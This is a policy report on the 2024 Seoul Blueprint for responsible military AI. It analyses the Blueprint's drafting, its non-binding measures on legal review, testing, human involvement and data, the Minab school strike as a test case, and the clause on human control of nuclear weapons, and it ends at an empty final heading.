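# The 2024 Seoul Blueprint for Action on responsible military AI

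## What the Blueprint is, how it was drafted and what status it has

The Blueprint for Action is a non-binding statement of principles on the military use of artificial intelligence (AI). Governments adopted it in Seoul on 10 September 2024, at the end of the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands and South Korea had started the summit series in The Hague the year before. The Blueprint's 20 numbered paragraphs cover how states should develop, test, use and oversee military AI, including one on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) gives the number of states that endorsed the Blueprint as 61. China took part in the summit but did not endorse the text. Endorsement is a government's public statement of support and creates no legal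 duty.

The summit ran for two days, 9 and 10 September. Daum News' *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024), a Korea Herald article, reports the foreign ministry's count of 1,952 participants from 96 countries, including 38 officials of ministerial rank. Over 90 states sent representatives to the ministerial roundtable on the second day, and the closing session that followed endorsed the text. The exact wording is available in The Readable's *Full statement* (2024), which the news outlet printed that evening from a copy the South Korean government had provided. This version matches the copy in general circulation, REAIM (2024), paragraph for paragraph.

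### Why the summits began beside the UN talks

When the Netherlands and South Korea planned the first summit, governments were already discussing AI in weapons through a group of government experts in Geneva. The group meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties, and deals with lethal autonomous weapons systems, which can kill without a human giving the final order to fire. Much military use of AI falls outside that subject. Decision-support software, for example, analyses data and recommends options, such as targets, to a human who decides. It is not an autonomous weapon, however heavily the human relies on its recommendation, because a person still gives the order.

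Manoj Harjani, a researcher at RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, writes in *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) that the two governments began the summits because they wanted a broader dialogue than the CCW discussions, which he dates from 2016. In its call for proposals for the first summit, the Government of the Netherlands (2022) had left autonomous weapons to "the appropriate fora" and chosen military applications of AI in general as its topic. Paragraph 4 of the Blueprint lists applications that may deserve particular attention from policymakers: AI-enabled weapons, decision-support systems for combat, and AI in cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. The CCW discussions in Geneva cover only some of the AI-enabled weapons on this list.

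The Geneva talks have moved slowly. At a review conference in November 2026, nearly 100 countries favoured negotiating a legally binding ban on fully autonomous weapons, but the United States was among those that opposed a mandate to do so. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) gives two accounts of the outcome. The Swiss broadcaster swissinfo reported only a minimal consensus, while the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, welcomed a mandate to begin drafting an instrument on the use of such weapons. Both are accurate, because the parties agreed to start drafting but left open whether the instrument will be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the lack of agreement on that point to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. The target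 date is 2028, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026).

The UN has since taken up the wider subject of military AI, which was outside its agenda when REAIM began. States and civil society groups, including Privacy International (*Time to address the human rights implications of AI*, 2026), met in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026 for informal exchanges on military AI and international security. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) treats these discussions as a new forum alongside the existing ones.

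### The 2023 Call to Action

The first summit took place in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023 and drew some 2,000 delegates, according to the Government of the Netherlands (2023). It produced the Call to Action, a 25-paragraph text that REAIM (2023) addressed to governments, companies, universities and others. Most of it records shared concerns. Supporters recognised that they "do not and cannot fully comprehend and anticipate" what military AI will bring. They saw risks both in adopting AI late, which may leave a state behind militarily, and in adopting it without enough testing, which may cause accidental harm. Their firmest promise was to "work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable" for decisions. The closing paragraphs mainly contain invitations, including one for states to develop national strategies and principles.

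The Blueprint uses the word "weapon" and names international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict that protects civilians and limits how force may be used. The Call to Action contains neither term and refers to international law only in general.

GCSP's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023) reports that 57 states agreed to the Call, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. The Dutch foreign minister had claimed more than 60 in his closing remarks (Hoekstra (2023), in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*). The summit also led to a Global Commission, an expert body whose tasks included clarifying how to define AI in the military domain. The Blueprint's drafters later left that question open.

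### How the text came about

South Korea co-hosted the 2024 summit with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom, whose ministers appear together in *Dr Ng* (Singapore Ministry of Defence, 2024). The arrangement was meant to keep any one nation or organisation from dominating the discussion, according to Lee's Reuters report, *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*.

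Five regional consultations preceded the Blueprint. Asian states met in Singapore on 27 February 2024. A meeting in Istanbul on 23 May covered South East Europe, the Middle East, the South Caucasus and Central Asia. European and North American states met online on 30 May, African states in Nairobi on 6 June, and Latin American and Caribbean states in Santiago on 14 June. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), attended all five and wrote the main public account of them, *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2024).

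The day before each of the four in-person meetings, the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Geneva organisation, ran a forecasting exercise for participants. They worked through situations such as buying an AI surveillance system from abroad or making military decisions under high tension and time pressure. The consultations themselves followed a common list of questions, including what each region found hardest about responsible use, how it viewed the application of international humanitarian law, and what the next steps in governance should be. Attendance was wider than the Blueprint's later list of supporters. In Singapore, officials from 12 countries, including China and India, joined the three hosts, according to *REAIM Regional Consultations (ASIA) Held on February 26-27* (2024) from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

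Afina found agreement on general matters such as compliance with international law, human accountability and the need for training and expertise in poorer states. On what kind of agreement to aim for, governments were far apart:

- Some wanted a new treaty on military AI. Others preferred to settle autonomous weapons first, and others again thought existing law sufficient.
- European and North American states split between binding and voluntary rules. Those most wary of regulation did not want even a document that might prepare the way for a treaty.
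- African states generally gave priority to a regional instrument, with international rules kept general.
- Some Latin American and Caribbean states feared that prohibitions would hamper them against armed groups that use AI themselves.

Several paragraphs of the Blueprint correspond closely to what Afina recorded. Paragraph 7 includes regional legal instruments, which African participants had emphasised. Paragraph 14 acknowledges that states are at different stages and face different security concerns, and paragraphs 15 and 16 cover capacity-building. The resemblance fits the organisers' stated purpose of informing the summit, but it does not prove that the consultations produced the wording.

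Participants in the consultations did not agree on where the "military domain" ends, because fighting organised crime is a military task in some regions and a law enforcement task in others. The Blueprint leaves this unresolved and does not define "military domain", "AI" or "responsible". A state whose navy uses AI to track smugglers could therefore read the text as covering that system or not. Anyone comparing two states' records has to check first that both are counting the same things.

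### The three parts of the text

Paragraphs 1 to 6, on international peace and security, cover the benefits and risks of military AI, the applications that may need most attention, the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and the need to keep harmful capabilities from irresponsible actors. The nuclear clause is in paragraph 5.

Paragraphs 7 to 12, on implementation, contain most of what a defence ministry could act on. They cover legal compliance, national policies, testing and oversight, and paragraph 9 lists six principles for responsible use. Paragraphs 13 to 20, on future governance, discuss common understanding of the technology, help for developing countries, data, and the relation between REAIM and other efforts. Those efforts include the CCW expert group and the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a separate US-led text from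 2023.

The Blueprint balances caution with reassurance throughout. It states that controls on dangerous capabilities should not undermine fair access to AI for non-military purposes (paragraph 6), that efforts on responsible AI do not hamper research and innovation (paragraph 12), and that governance should be "flexible, balanced, and realistic" (paragraph 18). Governments that want to move fast can find support in the text as easily as those that want restraint.

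Later summaries of the Blueprint are sometimes worded more strongly than the original. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists "meaningful human control" among the Blueprint's principles in its background page for the 2026 summit, but the phrase is not in the Blueprint. Paragraph 9(e) calls for "appropriate human involvement", including measures on human judgement and control over the use of force, and leaves each state to decide what is appropriate.

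### What "non-binding" means in the text

In the Blueprint, the supporters "invite all stakeholders", including states, industry and universities, to do what its 20 paragraphs set out. All 20 complete that one sentence, so each begins with a verb for what stakeholders are invited to do.

| Opening verb | Paragraphs | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Recognize | 2, 3, 4, 13, 18 | 5 |
| Stress | 5, 8, 12, 15 | 4 |
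| Commit | 10, 16, 20 | 3 |
| Affirm | 1, 7 | 2 |
| Acknowledge | 9, 19 | 2 |
| Underscore | 6 | 1 |
| Encourage | 11 | 1 |
| Emphasize | 14 | 1 |
| Note | 17 | 1 |

Only three of the Blueprint's paragraphs begin with "Commit", and none commits supporters to changing how armed forces use AI. Paragraph 16 commits them to stronger international cooperation on capacity-building, and paragraph 20 to continued dialogue. Paragraph 10 lists many safeguards, including rigorous testing, national oversight and training, but commits supporters only to "further discussions" and to "promoting dialogue on developing measures" of this kind. A state with no testing rules would therefore meet paragraph 10 if it kept taking part in the talks.

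The other 17 paragraphs are statements of opinion or encouragement. A government that supports them publicly endorses certain views, such as that humans remain accountable for what military AI does. Others can press it politically to act on those views, but they cannot take it to court over the Blueprint.

The word "must" occurs twice in the Blueprint, in paragraphs 7 and 9(b), and both times it requires compliance with law that binds states whether or not they endorsed the Blueprint. Paragraph 11 only encourages states to develop effective procedures for legal review, in which a state checks that international law allows a new weapon or method of warfare before adopting it. But as RSIS points out, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already requires such reviews. The Blueprint's softer language does not excuse parties to that treaty from conducting them.

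The Blueprint also lacks the ratification procedure, deadlines, reporting requirement and monitoring body that treaties usually have.

### Whether a softer text was worth it

Ministers in Seoul described the Blueprint as a practical advance. Singapore's defence minister said that it contained "action-oriented guidelines", and his Dutch counterpart told Reuters that the process was moving from shared understanding towards action. These descriptions are generous given the verbs the Blueprint uses. Giacomo Persi Paoli, who heads UNIDIR's security and technology programme, was more modest, telling Lee that the document was "an incremental step forward" and warning that many countries might refuse to engage if the process went "too fast, too soon".

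The consultations support his view. Some Western governments were unwilling to accept even a text that might lead to a treaty, so fewer governments would probably have supported the Blueprint if its language had been binding. The CCW conference of November 2026 is further evidence, since its parties still could not agree to negotiate binding rules on a much narrower subject.

Critics answer that the concessions achieved too little. The Carnegie Council (2024) described the principles as the "lowest common denominator" and noted that roughly 30 governments represented at the summit declined to endorse even those. China, which had accepted the Call to Action, did not accept the Blueprint. This is a fair objection to any claim that soft wording guarantees wide support, but a weaker argument for a stricter text, which would hardly have won over governments that refused the mild one.

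Harjani's complaint in RSIS is more damaging, because meeting it would not have required a treaty. He accepts that binding rules may never come and that norms may have to take their place, but he finds the Blueprint lacking in guidance on how to carry it out, an institution to support that work, and money. The co-hosts could have supplied some of each. In *Closing Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul* (2024), South Korea's foreign minister conceded that the principles had yet to be turned into concrete actions. Seventeen months later, *Pathways to Action*, the outcome document of the third REAIM summit in A Coruña, still described the task in the same terms: "the time has come to take steps towards operationalization".

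## What the Blueprint asks states to do, and how to judge whether they have done it

The Blueprint's practical measures are in paragraphs 7 to 17. Most are only a clause or two long, so a defence ministry has to work out what each would involve, and an outsider has to decide what would prove that a state had carried it out. Rules that two endorsing states have published since the summit help with both tasks. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, is a directive covering AI across British defence, apart from low-risk uses such as office software. The *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (2025) from Japan's Ministry of Defense is narrower and applies to the development of defence equipment.

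### National policy

Paragraph 8 stresses the importance of national strategies, principles, standards and, "as appropriate", legislation. This is the easiest measure to check, since the evidence is a public document. It is also the easiest to meet without changing practice, because a strategy can repeat the Blueprint's principles but require nothing of officials. A stronger document specifies the systems it covers, makes a particular office responsible and separates compulsory rules from advice.

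JSP 936 uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended practice. For example, project teams must seek legal advice at the start of an AI project, but the directive only recommends identifying other sources of information so that the ministry understands how far AI advice influences an operator. The cover note calls the directive "the aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Teams that cannot comply may adapt even the compulsory requirements after assessing the risk. To judge British practice, an outsider would need to know how many projects have adapted them.

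### Legal review

Paragraph 11 encourages legal reviews, which Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires its parties to conduct for any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". Harjani notes in his RSIS commentary that only a few countries have the capacity to conduct these reviews, and that the Protocol does not define how to do so.

AI makes the job harder, he argues, because it is a general-purpose technology and not a countable object like a missile. A reviewer can examine a missile's guidance, warhead and intended targets and reach a conclusion that holds for every missile of that model. But engineers may retrain or update software after the review, and the version in use may then behave differently from the one the lawyers approved. The same program may also sort supply requests one month and rank targets the next.

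Decision-support software could also escape review because it does not strike anything itself. A ministry could properly review every missile but never examine the program that recommends their targets, on the ground that the program is not a weapon. The phrase "means or method of warfare" arguably covers such a program, but a state that reads the phrase narrowly can comply on paper without examining it.

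Useful evidence would include the review procedure, the changes to a system that trigger a new review, and the number of systems that reviewers rejected or sent back. A ministry could publish all of this without disclosing anything about a particular weapon.

Under Japan's guideline, officials first ask whether the AI's output affects any function with destructive capability. If it does not, the project counts as low-risk. If it does, reviewers including legal experts examine the concept, and the ministry cancels any project that would break international or domestic law or produce a lethal weapon that operates completely without human involvement. Projects that pass then undergo a technical review against seven requirements, among them reliability, verifiability and measures to stop operators relying too heavily on the system. The guideline does not extend beyond research and development,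 so it does not cover software updates to equipment already in service. It also deals mainly with prototypes, so it may not cover a targeting program that the ministry buys ready-made.

### Testing

Paragraph 10 lists testing and evaluation, "verification, validation and accreditation", national oversight, continuous monitoring and cyber security. Verification checks that engineers built a system to its specification, and validation checks that the system suits its intended use. Accreditation is an authority's formal decision to allow that use. Supporters need only discuss the listed measures, so a ministry has to do more than the text asks before it can show that it has put any of them in place.

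Good evidence would include the version tested, the test conditions, the failure rate and whether the testers were independent of the supplier. A single average can hide the failures that matter most. The Maven Smart System, a US military targeting platform, could identify objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report cited by Air Force Times. Its rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. A commander who knew only the average would have overestimated the system's accuracy in those conditions. The figures are old, and the system may well have improved since.

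When the British military buys a robotic system from the civilian market, JSP 936 requires staff to identify how military conditions differ from those the system was designed for, and to test for any loss of performance. A ministry that accepts the supplier's results without checking them, or does not retest after an update, has met paragraph 10 only formally.

### Human involvement, training and explanation

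Under paragraphs 9(c) and 9(e), humans remain responsible for what military AI does, and states keep an "appropriate" level of human involvement. Most armed forces can truthfully say that a person approves every strike, but this is weak evidence of appropriate involvement, because someone who approves a long list of recommendations in a hurry may add nothing to them. Better evidence would be how long approvers have for each decision, what they see besides the recommendation, and how often they refuse. If they almost never refuse, either the software is very good or the check is a formality. A ministry can find out which by planting errors in exercises and counting how many the approvers catch.

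Such exercises would also be better evidence of training than attendance figures, which prove little. Paragraph 9(f) states that relevant personnel should be able to "understand, explain, trace and trust" what AI produces. Trust is an odd item on this list, since operators also need to know when to distrust a system. Tracing is probably the most practical. Engineers often cannot explain why a neural network produced a particular output, but they can build a display that shows which records a recommendation draws on and how old they are.

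### Data, shared practice and help for other states

In paragraph 17, supporters note that data is crucial and acknowledge a need for further discussion of how to govern it. The policies they list cover collection, storage, processing, exchange, deletion and protection, but not keeping data accurate and up to date. This is a serious gap in a text that covers targeting software.

A ministry that took the paragraph seriously would give each database an owner, set a date for rechecking each entry, and make sure corrections reach every connected system. Outsiders will rarely see the data because, as Harjani points out, military datasets are sensitive and states have no incentive to open them to scrutiny. An auditor with security clearance could still sample the records and publish the share that were out of date.

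Paragraphs 11, 15 and 16 concern the exchange of good practice and help for developing countries. States can most easily report that their officials attended a conference, but money, seconded experts, case studies that include failures, and new policies in the countries that received help would be better evidence. Some exchange has clearly taken place. UNIDIR ran a further round of regional consultations in 2025, with Kenya again hosting the African meeting. The resulting report, *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (UNIDIR, 2026), collects national policies and good practices, and covers procurement and incident response.

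### Whether the Blueprint led to the British and Japanese rules

Both sets of rules would almost certainly have appeared without the Blueprint. The *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) record an official saying, four months before the Seoul summit, that the British ministry had "recently internally published" JSP 936. The public version followed in November. Its foreword and introduction trace the directive to the ministry's own AI strategy and its 2022 policy on AI ethics. The cover note stresses compatibility with NATO allies, and none of these passages mentions REAIM.

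Japan had promised its guideline in an AI strategy of July 2024. When the defence minister announced the guideline on 6 June 2025, he presented it as following from the 2024 policy (*Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani* (2025)). The guideline mentions REAIM in one sentence, about an outcome document that Japan supports, but does not name the Blueprint. It gives far more space to the US-led Political Declaration, including a table of the declaration's ten measures.

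Both governments can therefore point to conduct that matches parts of the Blueprint, but not to conduct that the Blueprint changed. How well they follow their own rules is harder to establish:

- Each major organisation in the British ministry has appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. The source is the ministry's own progress report, and it shows that the posts exist, not that the officers have stopped or changed a project.
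- The second part of JSP 936, with the toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page for project teams that the ministry's research laboratory helped to create.
- In Japan, ministry officials screen the ministry's own projects. The Japan Times identifies this as a challenge to objectivity, and adds that the guideline's effectiveness depends on how much companies disclose about AI data they treat as intellectual property.

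### The Minab strike as a test case

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The United States endorsed the Blueprint in 2024, so the strike raises the question of what the text would require the country to show.

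US forces were using Maven, which Palantir supplies, to combine intelligence and recommend targets. Senior officials said that it also helped choose the weapons, as Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports. With its help the military struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before Maven, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

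According to EconoTimes, people involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Maven then recommended the site as a target. US Central Command, which runs operations in the region, has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence (The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026)).

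The role of AI is disputed. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* blames outdated data and a highly accelerated targeting process, and rejects the idea that an AI language model was responsible. Anthropic's model Claude was part of Maven at the time, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes a human made the final decision.

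These accounts are more compatible than they seem, because software can process a wrong record as its makers intended and people can then act on the result. Even if Palantir is right, the United States may have fallen short on data or on human involvement, which the Blueprint treats as separate matters. The table lists what each measure would require and what has become public.

| Measure | What the United States would need to show | What has become public |
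|---|---|---|
| National policy (8) | The rules for AI-assisted targeting in force on 28 February | Central Command tightened its procedures after the strike |
| Legal review (11) | A review of Maven's use in recommending targets, repeated after major changes | The leaks concern data, staffing and reliance on Maven, and leave this open |
| Testing (10) | Tests of whether Maven or its users notice outdated records | The older accuracy figures measure the recognition of objects, a different skill |
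| Human involvement (9c, 9e) | Who approved the target, how long they had and what they checked | Some personnel trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site, according to Bloomberg's sources |
| Training and explanation (9f) | What operators had learned about Maven's limits, and whether they could see the age of the intelligence | Bloomberg's sources describe excessive confidence in Maven, but not the training behind it |
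| Data governance (17) | Who was responsible for updating the record, and why nobody did | An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the note and separate systems did not share information, as The Decoder reports from the Los Angeles Times |
| Exchange of lessons (11) | Findings that other states could use | The Pentagon has released none |

The evidence is strongest on data governance, where the Blueprint asks least of states. A state could hold every discussion that paragraph 17 calls for and still have a school on its list of military sites. The reports on human involvement are also troubling. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven had cut work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes, and Bloomberg also linked the absence of the civilian-harm specialists partly to staff cuts. If both claims are accurate, the military made recommendations much faster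 while reducing one of the checks on them. Having a person make the final decision would satisfy the wording of paragraph 9(c), but whether human involvement was "appropriate" under 9(e) depends on what that person could realistically check.

Nearly all of this comes from leaks. By March, a preliminary inquiry had pointed to US responsibility and outdated targeting data, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), and in October Representative Jason Crow asked when they would be released. The Pentagon had not published them by 26 November, when *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reviewed the campaign.

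### The lack of follow-up, and attempts to supply it

The Blueprint has no timetable, funding, reporting duty or monitoring body, so it gives other governments no way to obtain those findings. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* calls it "light" on how to carry out its actions and says the organisers of the 2026 summit recognised this.

Harjani proposed several remedies in January 2025. Each of the five co-hosts could lead a working group on one subject, and endorsing states could fund the Global Commission, the expert body that the first summit produced, to support them. He also suggested funding the work through regional organisations, which many countries might accept more readily than a global institution where they have less influence.

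The Commission published its own report, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025, at the end of a two-year mandate from the Dutch government. Its purpose was to turn the summit declarations into guidance that states, militaries and industry could use. Among its guiding principles are structured design and testing throughout a system's life, and support for people to exercise informed judgement when they develop or use AI. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) lists five core recommendations:

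- anchoring military AI in ethical principles and international law
- national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life
- a binding agreement on human control over nuclear weapons
- a permanent mechanism for dialogue
- a central network of experts to help states build capacity

The outcome document of the 2026 summit, the Pathways to Action, includes only the first two. The last two would have addressed much of the complaint about follow-up. RSIS suggests that states were wary of the cost of sustaining new multilateral platforms.

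The Pathways is still much more useful to a ministry than the Blueprint. On legal review, for instance, paragraph 16 of REAIM's later text invites states to conduct reviews of AI-enabled weapons, means and methods of warfare, and not only to develop procedures for them. Several other steps are specific enough for an outsider to check:

- Personnel go through structured training and a familiarisation phase before they use a system in operations (paragraph 13).
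- Testers link each system to the defined uses for which they have validated it, with certification where appropriate (15).
- Armed forces keep audit trails throughout a system's life, with mechanisms for reporting incidents and learning from them (18).
- States consider measures such as digital forensics and clear processes for investigations (20).
- Relevant departments designate a national focal point, such as a chief responsible AI officer (21).

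In the Minab case, investigators could have used an audit trail to see which records led to the recommendation and who approved it. The public might not have learned this, because the Pathways lets states decide what they can share consistent with national security. Its paragraph on data deals mainly with tampering and security breaches, so it too could miss a record that was merely old. The United States did not endorse the Pathways, which, like the Blueprint, is voluntary.

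The companies that build the software hold much of the evidence a ministry needs. At the 2026 summit, UNIDIR and the UN human rights office launched voluntary guidelines for these companies, which are also meant to help governments with responsible procurement. A ministry can require auditor access, full test results and prompt incident reports in its own contracts, which would bind the supplier, without waiting for the industry to adopt the guidelines.

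## The clause on human control over nuclear weapons

Paragraph 5 is the only part of the Blueprint that deals with nuclear weapons. Under its first half, AI should not help states or terrorist groups acquire weapons of mass destruction, and it should support arms control. The second half is the nuclear clause. In the text that REAIM published, supporters consider it "especially crucial" to have "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons.

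A state can use AI in nuclear systems, for example to analyse satellite images or draft attack options, and still act consistently with the clause, provided that humans keep control of the critical actions. The wording would have little purpose if AI were excluded from nuclear command and control, the people, sensors, networks and procedures through which leaders receive warnings, make decisions and send orders.

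### What each part of the clause means

The clause requires both "human control and involvement", so it is not enough for a person to be involved only by watching a screen or signing a form. Someone must also be able to stop or change the action. This is stricter than paragraph 9(e), which calls only for "appropriate" involvement.

The main limit of the clause is the phrase "all actions critical to". The clause calls for human control only over critical actions, and the Blueprint doesn't list them. Two governments with identical systems could classify different actions as critical, and both could claim to follow the text.

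"Informing and executing" extends the clause to actions before and after a decision. Those that inform a decision include detecting missiles, judging whether an attack is real and preparing options. Those that execute it include sending the order, confirming that it is genuine and launching the weapons. The clause does not list the decision itself, presumably because the drafters assumed a human leader would make it.

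"Sovereign decisions" are decisions a state makes for itself. The phrase leaves each government to decide when it would use nuclear weapons and who may order their use, and it gives other states no basis for demanding an inspection. The clause covers only the employment of nuclear weapons, so AI that guards a warhead store or schedules maintenance falls outside it.

The clause's closing words, "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons", matter most to states that want to abolish these weapons. A rule on how to control nuclear use could look like acceptance that some countries will keep nuclear weapons. The phrase allows a government to support human control without accepting this, though it creates no duty to disarm.

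### Where the wording came from

The core of the clause is older than the REAIM summits. In August 2022 the United States, the United Kingdom and France submitted a joint working paper to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises five nuclear-weapon states and bars its other parties from acquiring such weapons. The three governments committed to human control in the same words paragraph 5 later used, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Two months earlier, in its defence AI strategy, the United Kingdom had promised to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons however it used AI.

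The United States put the wording into the first version of its Political Declaration in February 2023, during the summit in The Hague. The sentence now began "States should maintain" (Washington Examiner, *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*), which changed a pledge by three governments about their own arsenals into a recommendation to every state.

The revised declaration of November 2023 does not contain the sentence. None of the ten measures in AGORA's unofficial copy of the text, *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), mentions nuclear weapons. Steene and Jenks comment on all ten in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) but do not explain the omission, although Steene, a Pentagon policy adviser, helped develop the declaration. The 32 states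 that had endorsed the declaration by 1 November 2023 therefore took no position on nuclear weapons by doing so.

The Blueprint restored the sentence ten months later and added the reference to a world free of nuclear weapons. It gave the wording many more supporters than the three governments that had first used it.

China did not endorse the Blueprint, but it agreed to a narrower statement soon afterwards. At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China had never said this before, according to Connecticut Public's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear decisions* (2024).

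### From warning to launch

A false alarm shows how much the two formulas differ. Suppose a state's satellites and radars record thousands of heat sources and moving objects every day, and an AI system discards those it classifies as harmless. One night it mistakes a harmless event for a missile launch. The table traces the alarm from the sensors to a possible launch in response.

| Step | What happens | Blueprint | Biden-Xi statement |
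|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | AI filters the sensor data and raises an alarm | Covered if filtering is a "critical" action | Not covered |
| Assessment | Officers judge whether the attack is real | Covered, as informing the decision | Not covered |
| Options | Planners or software prepare possible responses | Covered, as informing the decision | Not covered |
| Decision | The leader decides whether to use nuclear weapons | Implied | Covered |
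| Order | Staff authenticate and transmit the order | Covered, as executing the decision | Not mentioned |
| Launch | Crews carry out the order | Covered, as executing the decision | Not mentioned |

The AI filter makes no difference under the Biden-Xi statement, because a leader who personally orders a launch in response to the false alarm has kept human control over the decision, however bad the information was.

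The answer depends on whether filtering is a critical action, which the Blueprint does not settle. There is a strong case that it is, because officers further along the chain never see the data that the software discarded. A government could reply that filtering is routine data processing and that the critical action is the officers' assessment of the alarm.

A government that accepts the stronger reading still has to work out what control of the filter would involve. The software is used because nobody can check thousands of sensor measurements by hand. A workable version would let an officer call up the raw data behind an alarm, compare it with data from a different kind of sensor, and switch the filter off. An officer who is told only that an attack is under way has much less control.

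### How a state could lose control with a human still in the chain

Governments often say their policy is to keep a human "in the loop". The US Department of Defense defined the phrase in 2012 for weapons that need an operator to select and authorise specific targets. With a human "on the loop", the system acts by itself and a person can only intervene to stop it. These definitions fit a missile launcher better than a warning system, where nobody authorises each reading. The Arms Control Association finds no agreed definitions or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on how to apply the principle. A state can therefore keep its promise by adopting a definition that its existing system already meets.

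Time is another problem. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an incoming American strike that did not exist. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged correctly that the system had malfunctioned and delayed reporting the alarm. He could be sure that nothing had happened only after 23 minutes. As the Washington Examiner recounts, he told the BBC that no rule limited how long he could think, but he knew every second of delay took valuable time from the leadership. His case is good evidence that a human can stop a machine's error, but the outcome depended heavily on one officer's willingness to wait. AI that produces assessments faster could give leaders more time to think, or commanders could use the time saved to demand a faster answer.

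People may also trust the machine too much. Steene and Jenks describe this tendency, called automation bias, as reflexively agreeing with a system's recommendations without properly judging the context. RSIS warns that operators under pressure are vulnerable to it because a model's advice can look more objective than a colleague's. Some US personnel reportedly trusted Maven's recommendations too much in the Minab strike, which suggests that the danger is real in conventional targeting. Nuclear crews work under different procedures, so the comparison with them is limited.

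Better software could make the problem worse in one respect. If sensors recorded 1,000 harmless events a day and a filter mistook one in 100,000 for an attack, officers would see a false alarm about every 100 days and would learn to question alarms. If engineers made the filter 100 times more accurate, officers would see a false alarm about once in 27 years. Fewer false alarms would improve safety, but the officer who eventually received one would probably never have seen the system make a mistake.

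Training AI for nuclear warning is also hard because, as RSIS points out, little data exists to train or test the models. A system that does well in simulations may therefore fail in a real crisis. An adversary could also tamper with the training data so that the software ignores certain threats, and the operators might not discover this until a crisis. In both cases a human would still make the final decision, but on information that nobody had properly checked.

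### What nuclear-armed states have said

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some statement in favour of human control. The Arms Control Association's survey, last reviewed in July 2026, has no entry for Israel or North Korea. The table lists recent statements by six of the seven and shows how many of the steps from warning to launch each statement covers.

| State | Statement | Steps covered |
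|---|---|---|
| United States | Its May 2026 report to the NPT conference promises a human "in the loop" for informing and executing the President's decisions to start or end nuclear use | Before, during and after the decision |
| France | Its report to the same conference cites the 2022 commitment | Before, during and after the decision |
| Russia | Its report describes human involvement and judgement as playing "a decisive role" in the nuclear field | Not specified |
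| China | A November 2025 white paper calls for human control of "all relevant weapons systems" | Not specified |
| India | Its foreign secretary said in February 2026 that nuclear decisions "will remain under human control" | The decision |
| Pakistan | A submission to the UN supports "meaningful human control" over decisions on nuclear employment | The decision |

The seventh, the United Kingdom, still relies on its 2022 pledges and its endorsement of the Blueprint. Russia objects to using the term "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not clearly define it. The objection has some merit, but Russia's own phrase, "a decisive role", is no clearer.

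The United States has kept this commitment through a change of government. The Biden administration used very similar wording in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and the Trump administration's 2026 report added the words "in all cases". Congress has also made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to execute the President's nuclear decisions.

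### What outsiders can check

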